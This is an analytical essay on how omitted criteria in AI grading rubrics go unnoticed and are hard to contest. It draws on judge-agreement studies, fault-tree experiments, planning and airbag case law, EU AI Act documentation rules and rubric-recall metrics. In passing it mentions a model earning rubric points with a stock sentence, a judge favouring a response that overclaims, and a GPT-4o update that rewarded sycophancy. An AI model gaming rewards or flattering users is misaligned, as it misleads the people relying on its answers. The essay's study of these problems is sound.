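Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges apply ResearcherBench's 931 criteria to reports from three systems. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% for those about depth or listing items. Deleting the critical-analysis criteria would therefore make the rubric check less but look more reliable, because average agreement would rise.

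Adding human graders does not help reveal a missing criterion if they use the same rubric. Xu and colleagues compared five AI judges with computer science researchers on ten responses, but the researchers used the benchmark's own rubrics. The comparison could show that a judge misread a criterion, but not that the rubric lacked one. Xu and colleagues also tried the rubrics on sample reports, but their stated aim was to find and refine problematic criteria.

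Ye and colleagues ran similar checks on Claw-Eval. On 300 sampled criteria, the AI judges' scores matched the human scores exactly 95% of the time. When the researchers varied the weight of task completion from 0.5 to 1.0, giving the rest to recovery from technical errors, the ranking of models by average score hardly changed. Its correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.93. These results are good reason to trust the verdicts and the balance between the two components. But both checks would have given equally good results if every rubric had lacked an important criterion on which the models happened to do equally well.

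A disagreement between a rubric and an overall judgment could reveal a missing criterion, but researchers may blame the judge. *DeepResearch RewardBench* describes a case in which one report scored clearly higher on the rubric but three AI judges preferred the other. The paper treats this as a failure by the judges. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the report they preferred were better at something the rubric omitted.

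### The fault-tree experiments

A missing criterion would matter little if people reading the rubric could sense that something was missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested a similar ability in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers use these diagrams, called fault trees, to group the ways a system can go wrong into branches.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment's design. One group of college students saw a full tree of reasons a car might not start, with six branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. Two other groups saw trees with only three of the six. Every tree also had a branch for all other problems, and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. The students then estimated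 how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief together. Those whose tree lacked these three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only about 16% there, roughly double the original 7.8%. They assigned the other 31 percentage points to the three branches they could see.

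A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures less likely overall. In a repeat of the experiment, professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

Later work has mostly disputed the explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three possibilities. People may fail to think of causes that are not on the page, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. The experiment identified the failure to think of causes as a broad threat to such estimates, and uncertainty about the branches added to it.

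Both problems could affect someone who checks a rubric. A reviewer of the job-offer rubric may never think of the user's right to decide. If they do, they may assume that "Discusses options for the mother's care" covers it, since options imply a choice.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about rubrics. Students estimated how often cars break down, which is a question of fact, and nobody asked them to name the missing branches. A reviewer told to look for gaps might do better. But most rubrics lack the warning and the line for everything else that the students had.

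### The objectives people forget

Looking for gaps means thinking of values that are not on the page. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) studied how well people do this for their own decisions. In three studies, business students listed every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme or a summer internship. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a longer master list and marked which of those they had already named.

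| | MBA choice, full-time students | MBA choice, executive students | Internship choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already named without help | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each study, the students had failed to name more than half of the objectives they later ticked. The internship students were making the decision at the time, and had a week to think about it, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

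The students had forgotten objectives that they considered important. Among the full-time MBA students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five. People might rank an objective higher because they remember thinking of it themselves, so the executive students ranked theirs about a week later. Of these, 79% had missed one of their top five and 35% had missed the most important one. The internship students rated the objectives they had forgotten 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had named.

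Seeing a list of plausible objectives may also lead people to think they care about things they would never have missed. Bond and colleagues doubt that students ticked extra items to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and the ratings were high. They also added an invented objective to the internship ratings, and it averaged only 2.9. But that objective was not on the master list, so its low rating does not show how many doubtful items people would have ticked. The studies also did not test whether forgetting objectives led to worse decisions.

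A business case avoids some of these problems. Keeney interviewed 12 executives at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, about the aims of its new software company. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, employees and shareholders. The executives could revise their lists afterwards. Together they produced 39 objectives, and the group agreed that the combined list represented the company's aims. The average executive had named only 36% of these objectives. The true share may be even lower, because an objective that all 12 forgot would not be among the 39.

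Finding an omission differs from finding a low weight much as naming an objective differs from recognising one. To notice that the job-offer rubric omits the user's right to decide, a reviewer has to think of that right. If the rubric lists it for 1 point, the reviewer only has to recognise that it matters.

Reviewers can improve with help. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people consider too narrow a range of objectives and don't think deeply enough within that range. People named more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. A general warning that a list is incomplete, like the one in the fault-tree experiment, may be too weak without a demand for more items.

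### What a reviewer's yes can show

Ye and colleagues had two senior doctoral students in computer science audit the rubrics for 180 of Claw-Eval's 300 tasks. The full benchmark has 2,159 criteria, an average of 7.2 per task. For each audited task, the students saw the task, the full rubric and the evidence available to the grader, such as activity logs and files the agent had produced. They answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the rubric matched the ability the task was meant to measure, whether it covered the key conditions for success, and whether the grader had the evidence it needed. They settled their answers through discussion.

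| Task group | Tasks audited | Key conditions covered | Tasks with inadequate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 | 98.0% | 2 |
| Multimodal (images, video and documents) | 50 | 92.0% | 4 |
| Conversations over several turns | 30 | 96.7% | 1 |
| All | 180 | 96.1% | 7 |

The audit is better evidence than agreement between judges, because the auditors were at least asked about omissions. They also said no seven times, so they did not approve everything. Many of the tasks have fairly concrete conditions for success, such as notifying the right person or producing a working web page. An auditor with access to the agent's files has a reasonable chance of noticing when a rubric omits one.

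However, the auditors read the rubric before deciding whether it was complete. If they resembled the people in the fault-tree experiments, some of their yes answers meant only that they could not think of anything else. The audit did not measure what share of the incomplete rubrics they caught. Assuming no false alarms, 3.9% of the rubrics had a gap if the auditors caught all of them, 7.8% if they caught half, and about 19% if they caught a fifth. Secretly deleting important criteria from some rubrics before the audit would have given an estimate of that share.

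The remaining faults also fit this concern. Ye and colleagues describe them as mostly unclear boundaries for partial credit and criteria whose scope could be more explicit, which are faults in lines the auditors could read. The question about "key" conditions was also narrow, so a yes is little evidence that the rubrics covered secondary values such as tone. The audit does support Ye and colleagues' conclusion, which is only that the rubrics are a reasonable way to measure what the benchmark sets out to measure.

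### Low weights that nobody reads

A low weight is easier to notice than an omission only if someone reads the rubric. At about 26 criteria each, the 12,519 medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' training set would contain about 325,000 criteria. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 900 hours, so in practice a low weight in one of those rubrics may be as hard to notice as an omission.

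Software can search a collection of rubrics that is too large to read. If a developer asks how much weight conciseness has, a program can find the relevant criteria and add up their points. The total will be small if the weights are low and zero if every rubric omits conciseness. Once someone has named the quality to search for, the program can detect either problem equally well.

A low weight is easier to notice than an omission when nobody has thought of the value. A program could group all the criteria by topic and total the points for each group. If conciseness had a low weight, it would appear as a group with a small total. If only some of the rubrics mentioned it, the program could also count those that did not. A value missing from every rubric would form no group. The objection therefore holds for manual reading, but a program can still find low weights, and omissions from single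 rubrics, without being told what to look for.

### Gaps that an expert sees at once

Some omissions are obvious. An emergency nurse who read a three-line rubric about chest pain would probably notice if it never mentioned calling for help. The results from business students partly support this, since 90% of the full-time students and 65% of the executive students named their most important objective without help. Omissions of less important criteria are easier to miss.

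Evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people notice omissions. The mechanics in the fault-tree study did little better than students. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. An expert reviewer is worth having, particularly for a short rubric with a serious gap, but if the expert finds no gap, that is only limited evidence that none exists.

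### Rubrics compared with reward models

Any rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, which has no list of criteria. To find out whether a reward model rewards leaving decisions to the user, a developer has to compare its scores for responses that do this and responses that don't. A low weight is therefore as hard to notice in a reward model as a zero weight.

Omissions from a rubric can be hard to see. If people often prefer a certain kind of response, a reward model can learn that preference even if nobody states the reason for it, whereas a rubric's author has to think of the reason.

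People might also trust a rubric more than they should because a tidy list looks complete, whereas a reward model gives them no list to mistake for a complete one. This is a conjecture, since the fault-tree experiments compared longer lists with shorter ones and didn't test what happens without a list.

### What has to come from outside the rubric

Suppose two people send the job-offer question in identical words. One wants to be told what to do, and the other wants help thinking it through. The rubric, the responses and the verdicts are the same for both. A check that uses only these must give the same result for both, so it cannot detect that the rubric omits something important to only one of them.

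The same reasoning applies to whether a weight is too low. If the rubric gives 1 point for leaving the decision to the user, that may be plenty for one person and far too little for another, and reading the rubric won't settle whether the weight is too low. But the rubric lists the criterion and its weight, so a reviewer knows to ask whether 1 point is enough.

A reviewer can find a low weight by reading the rubric, although judging whether the weight is wrong requires some knowledge of the task and the user. An omitted criterion doesn't appear in the rubric, so the reviewer needs outside information even to notice it. They may happen to think of the criterion, or may find it by comparing the rubric with another list of criteria or by studying responses that the rubric scores too high.

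## Why an omission is harder to contest than a low weight

Someone who notices a gap in a rubric still has to persuade the author to fill it. Suppose two critics want the job-offer rubric to give 3 points for "Leaves the decision to the user". The first critic has a version that gives it 1 point, while the second has the original version, which doesn't mention it.

A critic who thinks a weight is too low has less to do than one who thinks a criterion is missing. The first critic can point to the line in the rubric and propose a different number. They can also show the effect immediately, because the judge has already decided which responses meet the criterion. Raising the criterion's weight from 1 point to 3 puts response B, which leaves the choice open, ahead of response A, which tells the user what to do.

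| Step | Disputing a low weight | Disputing an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Name the value | The rubric names it | The critic has to name it |
| Make it checkable | The criterion exists | The critic has to write one |
| Show that it matters for the task | The author accepted this by listing it | The critic has to argue for it |
| Propose a weight | 3 instead of 1 | 3 |
| Show the effect on scores | Recalculate from existing verdicts | Get new verdicts on every response |

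The missing criterion is hard to word. "Respects the user's autonomy" is too vague for a judge to apply consistently. "Leaves the decision to the user" is clearer, but the critic must decide whether response C meets it, since C recommends the job and adds that the choice belongs to the user. Accepting C would let a model earn the points with a stock sentence, while rejecting it would make the criterion conflict with "Gives a clear recommendation". The author can object to either version, so the proposal may fail over its wording even if everyone agrees about the value.

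The new criterion also has to pass the filters that a listed criterion has already passed. Somebody has now thought of it, so four of the five filters described earlier remain. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all four would be about 41%.

The author may reply that autonomy is out of scope because the user asked whether to take the job, so the rubric should reward a useful answer to that question. The critic could respond that someone who asks for advice usually expects to keep control of the decision. If the author says that another test covers autonomy, the critic can ask which one.

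The author may instead say that an existing criterion, such as the one about options for the mother's care, covers the value. The critic can reply that A and C tie even though only C leaves the choice to the user.

The two replies are inconsistent, since a value that another criterion covers must be within the rubric's scope. But a critic who doesn't know which reply to expect has to prepare for both.

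A low weight is easier to dispute than an omission, but not always easier to change. No fact about the job-offer case proves that 3 points is right and 1 is wrong, and an author who chose 1 may stand by it. An author who forgot the criterion has no position to defend and might gladly add it.

### An absence with no decision to answer

How a critic can contest an omission depends on why the criterion is missing. Laufer and colleagues call an omission careless when the designers failed to properly consider the consequences of their choices, and deliberate when they considered the consequences and chose to ignore or conceal them. A critic can remedy a careless omission by pointing out what the designers missed, but challenging a deliberate one requires answering the designers' reason for it.

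Whoever wrote the job-offer rubric could have left the criterion out for several reasons. If judges had disagreed about it, clearer wording might help. If the writer believed that users want to be told what to do, evidence about users would be relevant. If the criterion would have lowered the score of the company's own model, the critic may need outside pressure more than a better argument. The writer may also have simply forgotten it. The critic can't tell from the omission alone which explanation is right, and the writer can wait for the objection and then choose whichever reason answers it best.

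Neither an omission nor a weight of 1 comes with a reason, but the weight is a visible decision that a critic can question. The author can hardly reply that the criterion is irrelevant after including it in the rubric.

A finished rubric doesn't show whether an omission was deliberate. If one of RubricBench's annotators proposed a criterion and the senior reviewer removed it, the rubric would look the same as if neither annotator had thought of it. When a language model writes the rubric, people may have decided only to use the model and accept its list, without deciding anything about the missing criterion. A critic would then have to challenge how the developer produces rubrics.

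Critics may also hear in reply that a model has already scored well. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating an "optimal" decision as ethically justified, because any decision is optimal under some choice of objective and constraints. Similarly, a good rubric score doesn't justify the list of criteria, because the score is calculated from that list.

### Who can see the rubric

A person using a chatbot sees the response but not the rubric that shaped it, and other people may see neither. In the job-offer case, the user's mother has a strong interest in the advice but takes no part in the conversation. Laufer and colleagues compare people in her position to those living downstream of a polluting factory, who may not know that someone else's decision is harming them. They also describe a company board with no union representative, which might put dividends ahead of pay because nobody on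 the board speaks for the employees.

An algorithm can be much easier to criticize when its objective is visible. Laufer and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm used to allocate health services and applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm predicted future health costs instead of health needs. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, it recommended too few of them for extra resources. Obermeyer's team could see the objective as well as the inputs and outputs, which they called an unusual feature of their data. A patient who had only their own result could not have traced the problem to the objective.

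A low weight is easier to contest than an omission only if the rubric is published. If nobody outside a company can read its rubric, a criterion worth 1 point is as safe from outside criticism as a missing one. Publication also helps critics of an omission, who can at least prove that the criterion isn't there.

OpenAI's disclosures show how much outside critics depend on what a company publishes. OpenAI published HealthBench's criteria and points, but HealthBench is a benchmark, and its contents don't reveal the rewards used to train ChatGPT. The Model Spec doesn't give the points or reward signals used in training either, so a reader could not have learned from it that the GPT-4o update would add a reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI explained that reward after it had withdrawn the update, when critics could help prevent a repeat but it was too late to prevent the launch.

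### What EU law requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure about what a model is trained to do. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes a detailed description of the training process, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

A rubric that supplies the reward is part of what the model is trained to optimise, so the documentation should arguably describe it. But the annex doesn't mention rubrics, and it doesn't require developers to list every criterion and its points or the values they left out. A developer might have to document a deliberate omission and its rationale among the key design choices, but it can't document an omission it didn't notice.

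Access to this documentation is also limited. Developers provide it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text of the Act as amended to July 2026. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice that developers may use to show compliance, national authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* limits requests to information that the authorities need for their tasks.

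Other people receive less.

| Reader | What Article 53 provides |
|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities | Annex XI documentation, on request |
| Companies building products on the model | A separate set of information, with protection for trade secrets |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the separate set of information. Its description of the model's development covers technical integration, input and output formats, and training data, but not what the model is designed to optimise for. The public summary covers training content, so it need not describe the reward. Confidentiality rules cover the information that authorities receive. Article 53 also exempts open-source models from both kinds of documentation if their weights and certain other details are public, unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

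A user who suspects that a model is too quick to make decisions for people has no right under Article 53 to read its training rubrics. An official at the AI Office might be able to obtain a description of them and ask about autonomy. But Article 53 doesn't require the developer to show that it considered autonomy, so the official would have to think to ask about it.

### When the law makes an omission easier to challenge

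The strongest counterexample to the claim that omissions are harder to contest comes from courts that review government decisions. These courts may overturn a decision because an official ignored a relevant factor, but they are often reluctant to overturn one just because the official gave that factor too little weight.

#### Tesco's offer to pay for a road

The distinction between omitting a factor and giving it little weight decided a dispute in Witney, an English town with severe traffic congestion and a single bridge over its river. Several companies wanted to build a superstore there, and Tesco offered to pay the full £6.6 million cost of a new road with a second river crossing. A planning inspector recommended Tesco's site, but the Secretary of State for the Environment chose a rival's. Tesco went to court, arguing that he had ignored its offer.

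In *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995), the law required the Secretary of State to have regard to the local development plan and "any other material considerations". Lord Keith, giving the main opinion in the House of Lords, said that "material" means relevant and that the courts decide what is relevant. If an official disregards a relevant consideration because they wrongly think it irrelevant, the decision cannot stand. But once the official has considered it, they decide how much weight to give it, and the courts can intervene only if the decision is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Lord Hoffmann added that the official may give a relevant consideration "no weight at all".

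Tesco lost because the Secretary of State had discussed the offer in his decision letter. He called the link between the store and the road tenuous, since a store would add less than 10% to the traffic expected from offices that already had permission. He also explained that the offer would not change the result even if he had to take it into account to some extent. Lord Keith saw this as a careful weighing of the offer.

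In a scoring formula, a criterion that the author considered and set to zero has the same effect as one that nobody thought of. Under the rule in Tesco, giving a relevant consideration zero weight would be lawful, but failing to consider it would not. The court looks at how the official reached the decision, which the formula does not record.

The distinction can be hard to apply even with a written explanation. The first judge to hear Tesco's case quashed the Secretary of State's decision because he had wrongly failed to treat the offer as material. The Court of Appeal reversed that judgment. Two years after deciding Tesco's case, the House of Lords drew the same line in *City of Edinburgh Council v Secretary of State for Scotland and Another*. A decision was open to challenge if the decision maker had failed to consider a relevant policy in the development plan, but the weight of a material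 consideration was for the decision maker alone.

#### The airbag option

In one American case, a challenge to an omission succeeded. In 1977, the US government required carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99%. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule might bring little benefit for a cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

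Insurance companies challenged the withdrawal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency normally acts unlawfully if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". The weakness of detachable belts might justify removing that option, but not airbags, which NHTSA still regarded as effective. The agency could have required airbags alone, but "not one sentence" of its statement discussed doing so.

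The lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons against an airbag requirement, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the likely public reaction. The court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself. A rubric's author faces no such rule, and can answer a critic with a reason that nobody had in mind when writing the rubric.

In the same judgment, at least, the justices found it easier to agree that NHTSA had ignored an option than that it had misjudged one. All nine agreed that the agency had to consider airbags, but they split five to four on whether it had been too quick to dismiss the benefits of detachable belts, a question it had discussed. The majority thought the agency had overlooked that a belt, once reattached, keeps working automatically. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, found the agency's explanation adequate,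 though "by no means a model".

The rule still matters in American law. Pierce (2026) sets out the *State Farm* test in detail. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should not intervene just because an action seems unwise, as long as the agency acted within its powers and gave a rational explanation. The duty is limited, because the US Supreme Court did not require agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative and stressed that airbags were already part of the existing standard. *Responding to Alternatives*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, notes that courts still lack a consistent way to decide which alternatives an agency must answer.

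### What the legal challengers had

Tesco and the insurers had advantages that a rubric's critic usually lacks. The first was that the decision-maker had a duty to consider relevant factors. Under the Tesco ruling, a developer's offer is material if it has more than a trivial connection with the proposed building. Once Tesco had shown such a connection, the Secretary of State had to take the offer into account. A rubric's author usually has no such duty and can dismiss a proposed criterion without considering it.

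They also had written reasons. The insurers could prove that NHTSA had not discussed an airbag requirement because the agency had published a statement explaining its decision, and the law required it to send the court a record of the proceedings. Omissions are much harder to prove without such documents. Lord Hoffmann observed in Tesco that local planning authorities gave no reasons for granting permission, so it was not easy to tell what view they had taken of a developer's offer. Even written reasons may not be enough to prove an omission. The Law Gazette reported that in another 1995 planning case, from Bolton, the House of Lords cautioned against inferring too much from a decision's failure to mention a material consideration.

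Finally, both challengers could go to a court with the power to set the decision aside. Planning law allowed Tesco to bring a case, and American law provided for judicial review of changes to safety standards. These routes favour people with a recognised interest and the money to go to court. Tesco was an unsuccessful applicant, and the challengers in *State Farm* were insurers, although people who might be injured in a crash had the most to lose.

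A win in court did not guarantee either challenger the outcome it wanted. If Tesco had won, the Secretary of State would only have had to reconsider. The US Supreme Court sent the airbag question back to NHTSA, which could still withdraw the rule if it adequately explained why.

A developer could adopt some of these practices without a new law. It could publish the values it considered, explain why it left some out, even if it listed them with a weight of zero, and commit to answering objections. It couldn't reasonably explain every possible omission separately. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training set alone had more than 12,500 rubrics, whereas NHTSA was explaining a single rule. But many rubrics raise the same questions, so one explanation could cover a whole collection.

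### How much institutions can change

These practices would not remove the difficulty of naming the missing value, which comes from omission itself. The insurers and Tesco didn't have to discover what the officials had supposedly ignored, because the government's own safety standard named airbags and Tesco had put its offer in writing. But the job-offer rubric rewards discussing the mother's care without checking whether the response considers what she wants. Someone has to think of her wishes and state them before any author or court can consider them.

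Most of the remaining difficulty comes from missing institutions. If rubric authors had a duty to respond, they would have to explain why they left out a value once a critic had named it and shown that it was relevant, and the critic would not have to guess whether the reason was "out of scope" or "already covered". A value is easy to name when a developer has publicly endorsed it, as OpenAI's Model Spec did in discouraging sycophancy. The main obstacles in that case are that critics can't see the rubric and its authors don't have to answer them. Better procedures would help much less with a value that nobody has yet articulated.

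A developer could respond to a critic by considering the criterion "Leaves the decision to the user", giving it no weight and publishing a reason. The reward would be unchanged, and so would the trained model, but the critic could then dispute the decision and answer the reason, as they could with a low weight.

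## Finding gaps by comparing a rubric with other lists of criteria

Someone has to identify a missing criterion before a developer can consider it, and other lists of criteria can help. An auditor can compare a rubric with one that experts wrote for the same task, check a whole set of rubrics against a general list of values, or ask several people to write criteria separately and see how far their lists overlap.

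### Comparing a rubric with an expert's

The auditor takes a reference rubric, usually the work of experts, and looks for each of its criteria in the rubric under audit. Two criteria match if they ask for the same thing, whatever their wording. Rubric recall is the share of the reference criteria that have a match:

rubric recall = reference criteria with a match ÷ all reference criteria

Suppose experts wrote the four-line version of the job-offer rubric, which includes "Leaves the decision to the user". The original rubric has only the other three lines, so its recall is 75%, and the unmatched line shows what is missing. Recall doesn't take points into account, so missing a 1-point line lowers it as much as missing a 10-point line.

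Zhang and colleagues used RubricBench's human-written rubrics as references to test five methods of writing rubrics with a language model.

| Method | Criteria per task | Rubric recall | Generated criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

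Even CheckEval missed almost half of the human criteria, although it wrote nearly 15 criteria per task and most of the human rubrics have only 4 to 6. It probably leads because it starts from broad criteria that people have chosen.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the rubric affects an AI judge's verdicts by having models pick the better response in each of the benchmark's 1,147 pairs. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the human choice 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it wrote itself and 84.9% with the human one. The gap between model-written and human rubrics was 27 points for DeepSeek and ranged from 22 to 28 across seven models. Without a rubric, DeepSeek did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because many pairs were selected to have a worse response that looks better, for example because it is longer or sounds more confident. The gap between the rubrics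 would presumably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

Omissions account for only part of the gap, because the model-written rubrics also contained bad criteria. In one pair, the user wants code that converts every possible SQL query into the form used by MongoDB, another kind of database. The human rubric requires the response to state that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric lacks this criterion and asks for particular libraries the user never mentioned. This rubric led the judge to prefer a response that claimed to handle everything over one that stated its limits.

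Another test comes closer to measuring omission alone. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge random subsets of the human criteria. Gemini-3-Flash scored 85.3% with up to eight criteria per task and 75.4% with only two. The remaining criteria were sound, so the loss of about 10 points came from leaving the others out. Even with two human criteria, Gemini-3-Flash scored far higher than it did with the complete rubrics it wrote for itself (58.0%). Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with 4 rubrics per task and 46.8% with 32.

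### What counts as a match

A recall figure depends heavily on how strictly the auditor matches criteria. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had a small open model write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and scored the similarity of its criteria to the physicians' from 0 to 1. With 0.2 as the minimum for a match, the model missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria, or 41.2% if it was given physicians' rubrics for similar conversations before writing. Lowering the minimum to 0.1 reduced the 41.2% to 2.4%. Recall figures from studies with different matching rules are therefore not comparable.

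One of Dhole and Agichtein's examples shows why the rule matters. A woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples to follow, the model wrote criteria about danger signs and urgent transfer, but none about working with the post's staff, who could help to stabilise her while she waited for transport. A lenient auditor might count the transfer criterion as a match for this advice and miss the gap.

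Borrowing from similar rubrics can also pass on their omissions. If no physician wrote a criterion about the patient's own wishes, the examples won't suggest one. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) instead uses the comments that experts write in the margins of actual work. It reports that revising rubrics based on these comments raised recall in five of six professional fields and lowered it in none.

### Criteria that someone found and then dropped

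A criterion can be missing because nobody thought of it or because someone discarded it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured the two causes separately. Its tasks came from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a company buys another business or signs a large contract. For each task, a language model read the documents and proposed several hundred criteria. A program then ranked them without access to the expert rubric.

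On the four test tasks, the expert rubrics had 58 to 73 criteria and the pools had 336 to 478 candidates. The pools contained 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but the top 60 candidates contained only 34.9%. For comparison, the researchers built a second ranking that used the expert rubric to pick the most useful candidates first.

| Candidates kept | Recall with the automatic ranking | Recall when the ranking uses the expert rubric |
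|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

A rubric made from the 60 top-ranked candidates would lack 65.1% of the experts' criteria. The model did not propose 12.4% of the experts' criteria, and the ranking dropped another 52.7%, or about four-fifths of those missing. A developer who keeps the discarded candidates can search them first for missing criteria.

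The ranking favours candidates that resemble many others in the pool. A requirement that the model generated once therefore ranks below one that it generated ten times in slightly different words, even if the rare one is more important. A consensus rule among human authors also favours common requirements over rare ones that may matter more.

Karkehabadi and colleagues also tested ways of enlarging the pool of candidates. Each new way of searching raised recall by 6 to 10 points. The best went through the contracts one provision at a time, and another followed each person or company from document to document. Producing more candidates with the existing methods added at most 1.5 points. For the job-offer rubric, asking a model ten times what makes a good answer would probably yield much the same list each time. Asking who else the decision affects might add the mother's wishes to the list.

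These figures come from only four test tasks. GPT-5.6-sol both wrote the candidates and judged whether they matched the experts' criteria, and nobody checked its matches by hand. If it accepted matches too loosely, the 87.6% is too high. Due diligence differs from personal advice because many of its criteria refer to facts in the documents, such as how much a contract is worth. A search through documents is less likely to find a value such as autonomy, which the documents may never mention.

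### Values that the experts also left out

An expert rubric can reveal a missing criterion only if the experts included it. If they had also forgotten "Leaves the decision to the user", the three-line job-offer rubric would have a recall of 100%. A model that proposed the missing criterion would get no credit for it. The proposal would instead raise the model's share of unmatched criteria, which Zhang and colleagues, like Dhole and Agichtein, call "hallucinations".

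Many of the unmatched criteria are probably reasonable. Zhang and colleagues rated how necessary 732 model-written criteria were and gave 17.9% the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of human-written ones. In the recall test, between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics, so some of the unmatched criteria must be at least somewhat relevant, unless the two samples were very different. RubricBench's reviewers also kept only criteria that they considered essential and agreed on, so a model may have proposed some that a reviewer had removed. An auditor should check whether the unmatched criteria reveal gaps in the expert rubric before dismissing them.

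### Checking a set of rubrics against a list of values

A general list of values can reveal an omission that every rubric author shares. The auditor builds a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each value, and enters the criterion's points under the value it checks. The job-offer rubric would look like this:

| Criterion | Financial security | Care for others | Clarity | Autonomy |
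|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the financial factors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discusses options for the mother's care | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a clear recommendation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Autonomy has a column because the auditor took it from the list, so the zero at the bottom is visible. (Penalties should count as positive numbers in this table. Otherwise a 5-point reward and a 5-point penalty for the same value would cancel out.)

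For a whole set of rubrics, the auditor also marks the tasks in which each value matters, preferably before looking at the criteria. Two figures then describe how the set treats a value:

- Its share of weight is the points for that value divided by all the points in the set.
- Its omission rate is the share of the tasks where it matters that have no criterion for it.

Suppose a set has 1,000 rubrics worth 10 points each, and 20 of them give autonomy 1 point, or 10% of their total. Autonomy then has 20 of the set's 10,000 points, or 0.2%. If autonomy matters in 300 tasks, including the 20 whose rubrics score it, the rubrics for the other 280 tasks (93% of the 300) omit it.

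A developer who looks only at the share of weight could misjudge what to fix. If all 1,000 rubrics gave autonomy 0.02 points, its share would still be 0.2%, but its omission rate would be zero. The developer would need to raise some weights rather than write the 280 new criteria needed in the original example.

The omission rate depends on a judgment about where the value matters. If autonomy mattered in only 100 tasks, the rate would be 80%, and if it mattered in 600, it would be 97%. The conclusion is the same in all three cases, but for a value that appears in more rubrics, the judgment could change the conclusion. Two people should separately mark the tasks where the value matters and report how often they agree.

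#### An audit of preference data

No published audit seems to have checked a large set of rubrics against a general list of values. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort nearly 13,000 criteria, which shows that labelling on this scale is practical, but they sorted them by whether each criterion rewarded the presence or absence of something.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) similarly audits preference data, the collections of AI responses that developers use to train reward models. Its list of values comes from articles in nine journals, mostly in philosophy. Five researchers labelled each of 6,501 entries in an Anthropic dataset with the one value that fitted it best. Their agreement on a trial set of 200 entries was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

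| Value | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to about 410,000 entries in three datasets. People checked 500 of its labels and found 84% correct. The two values concerned with information ranked highest in all three datasets.

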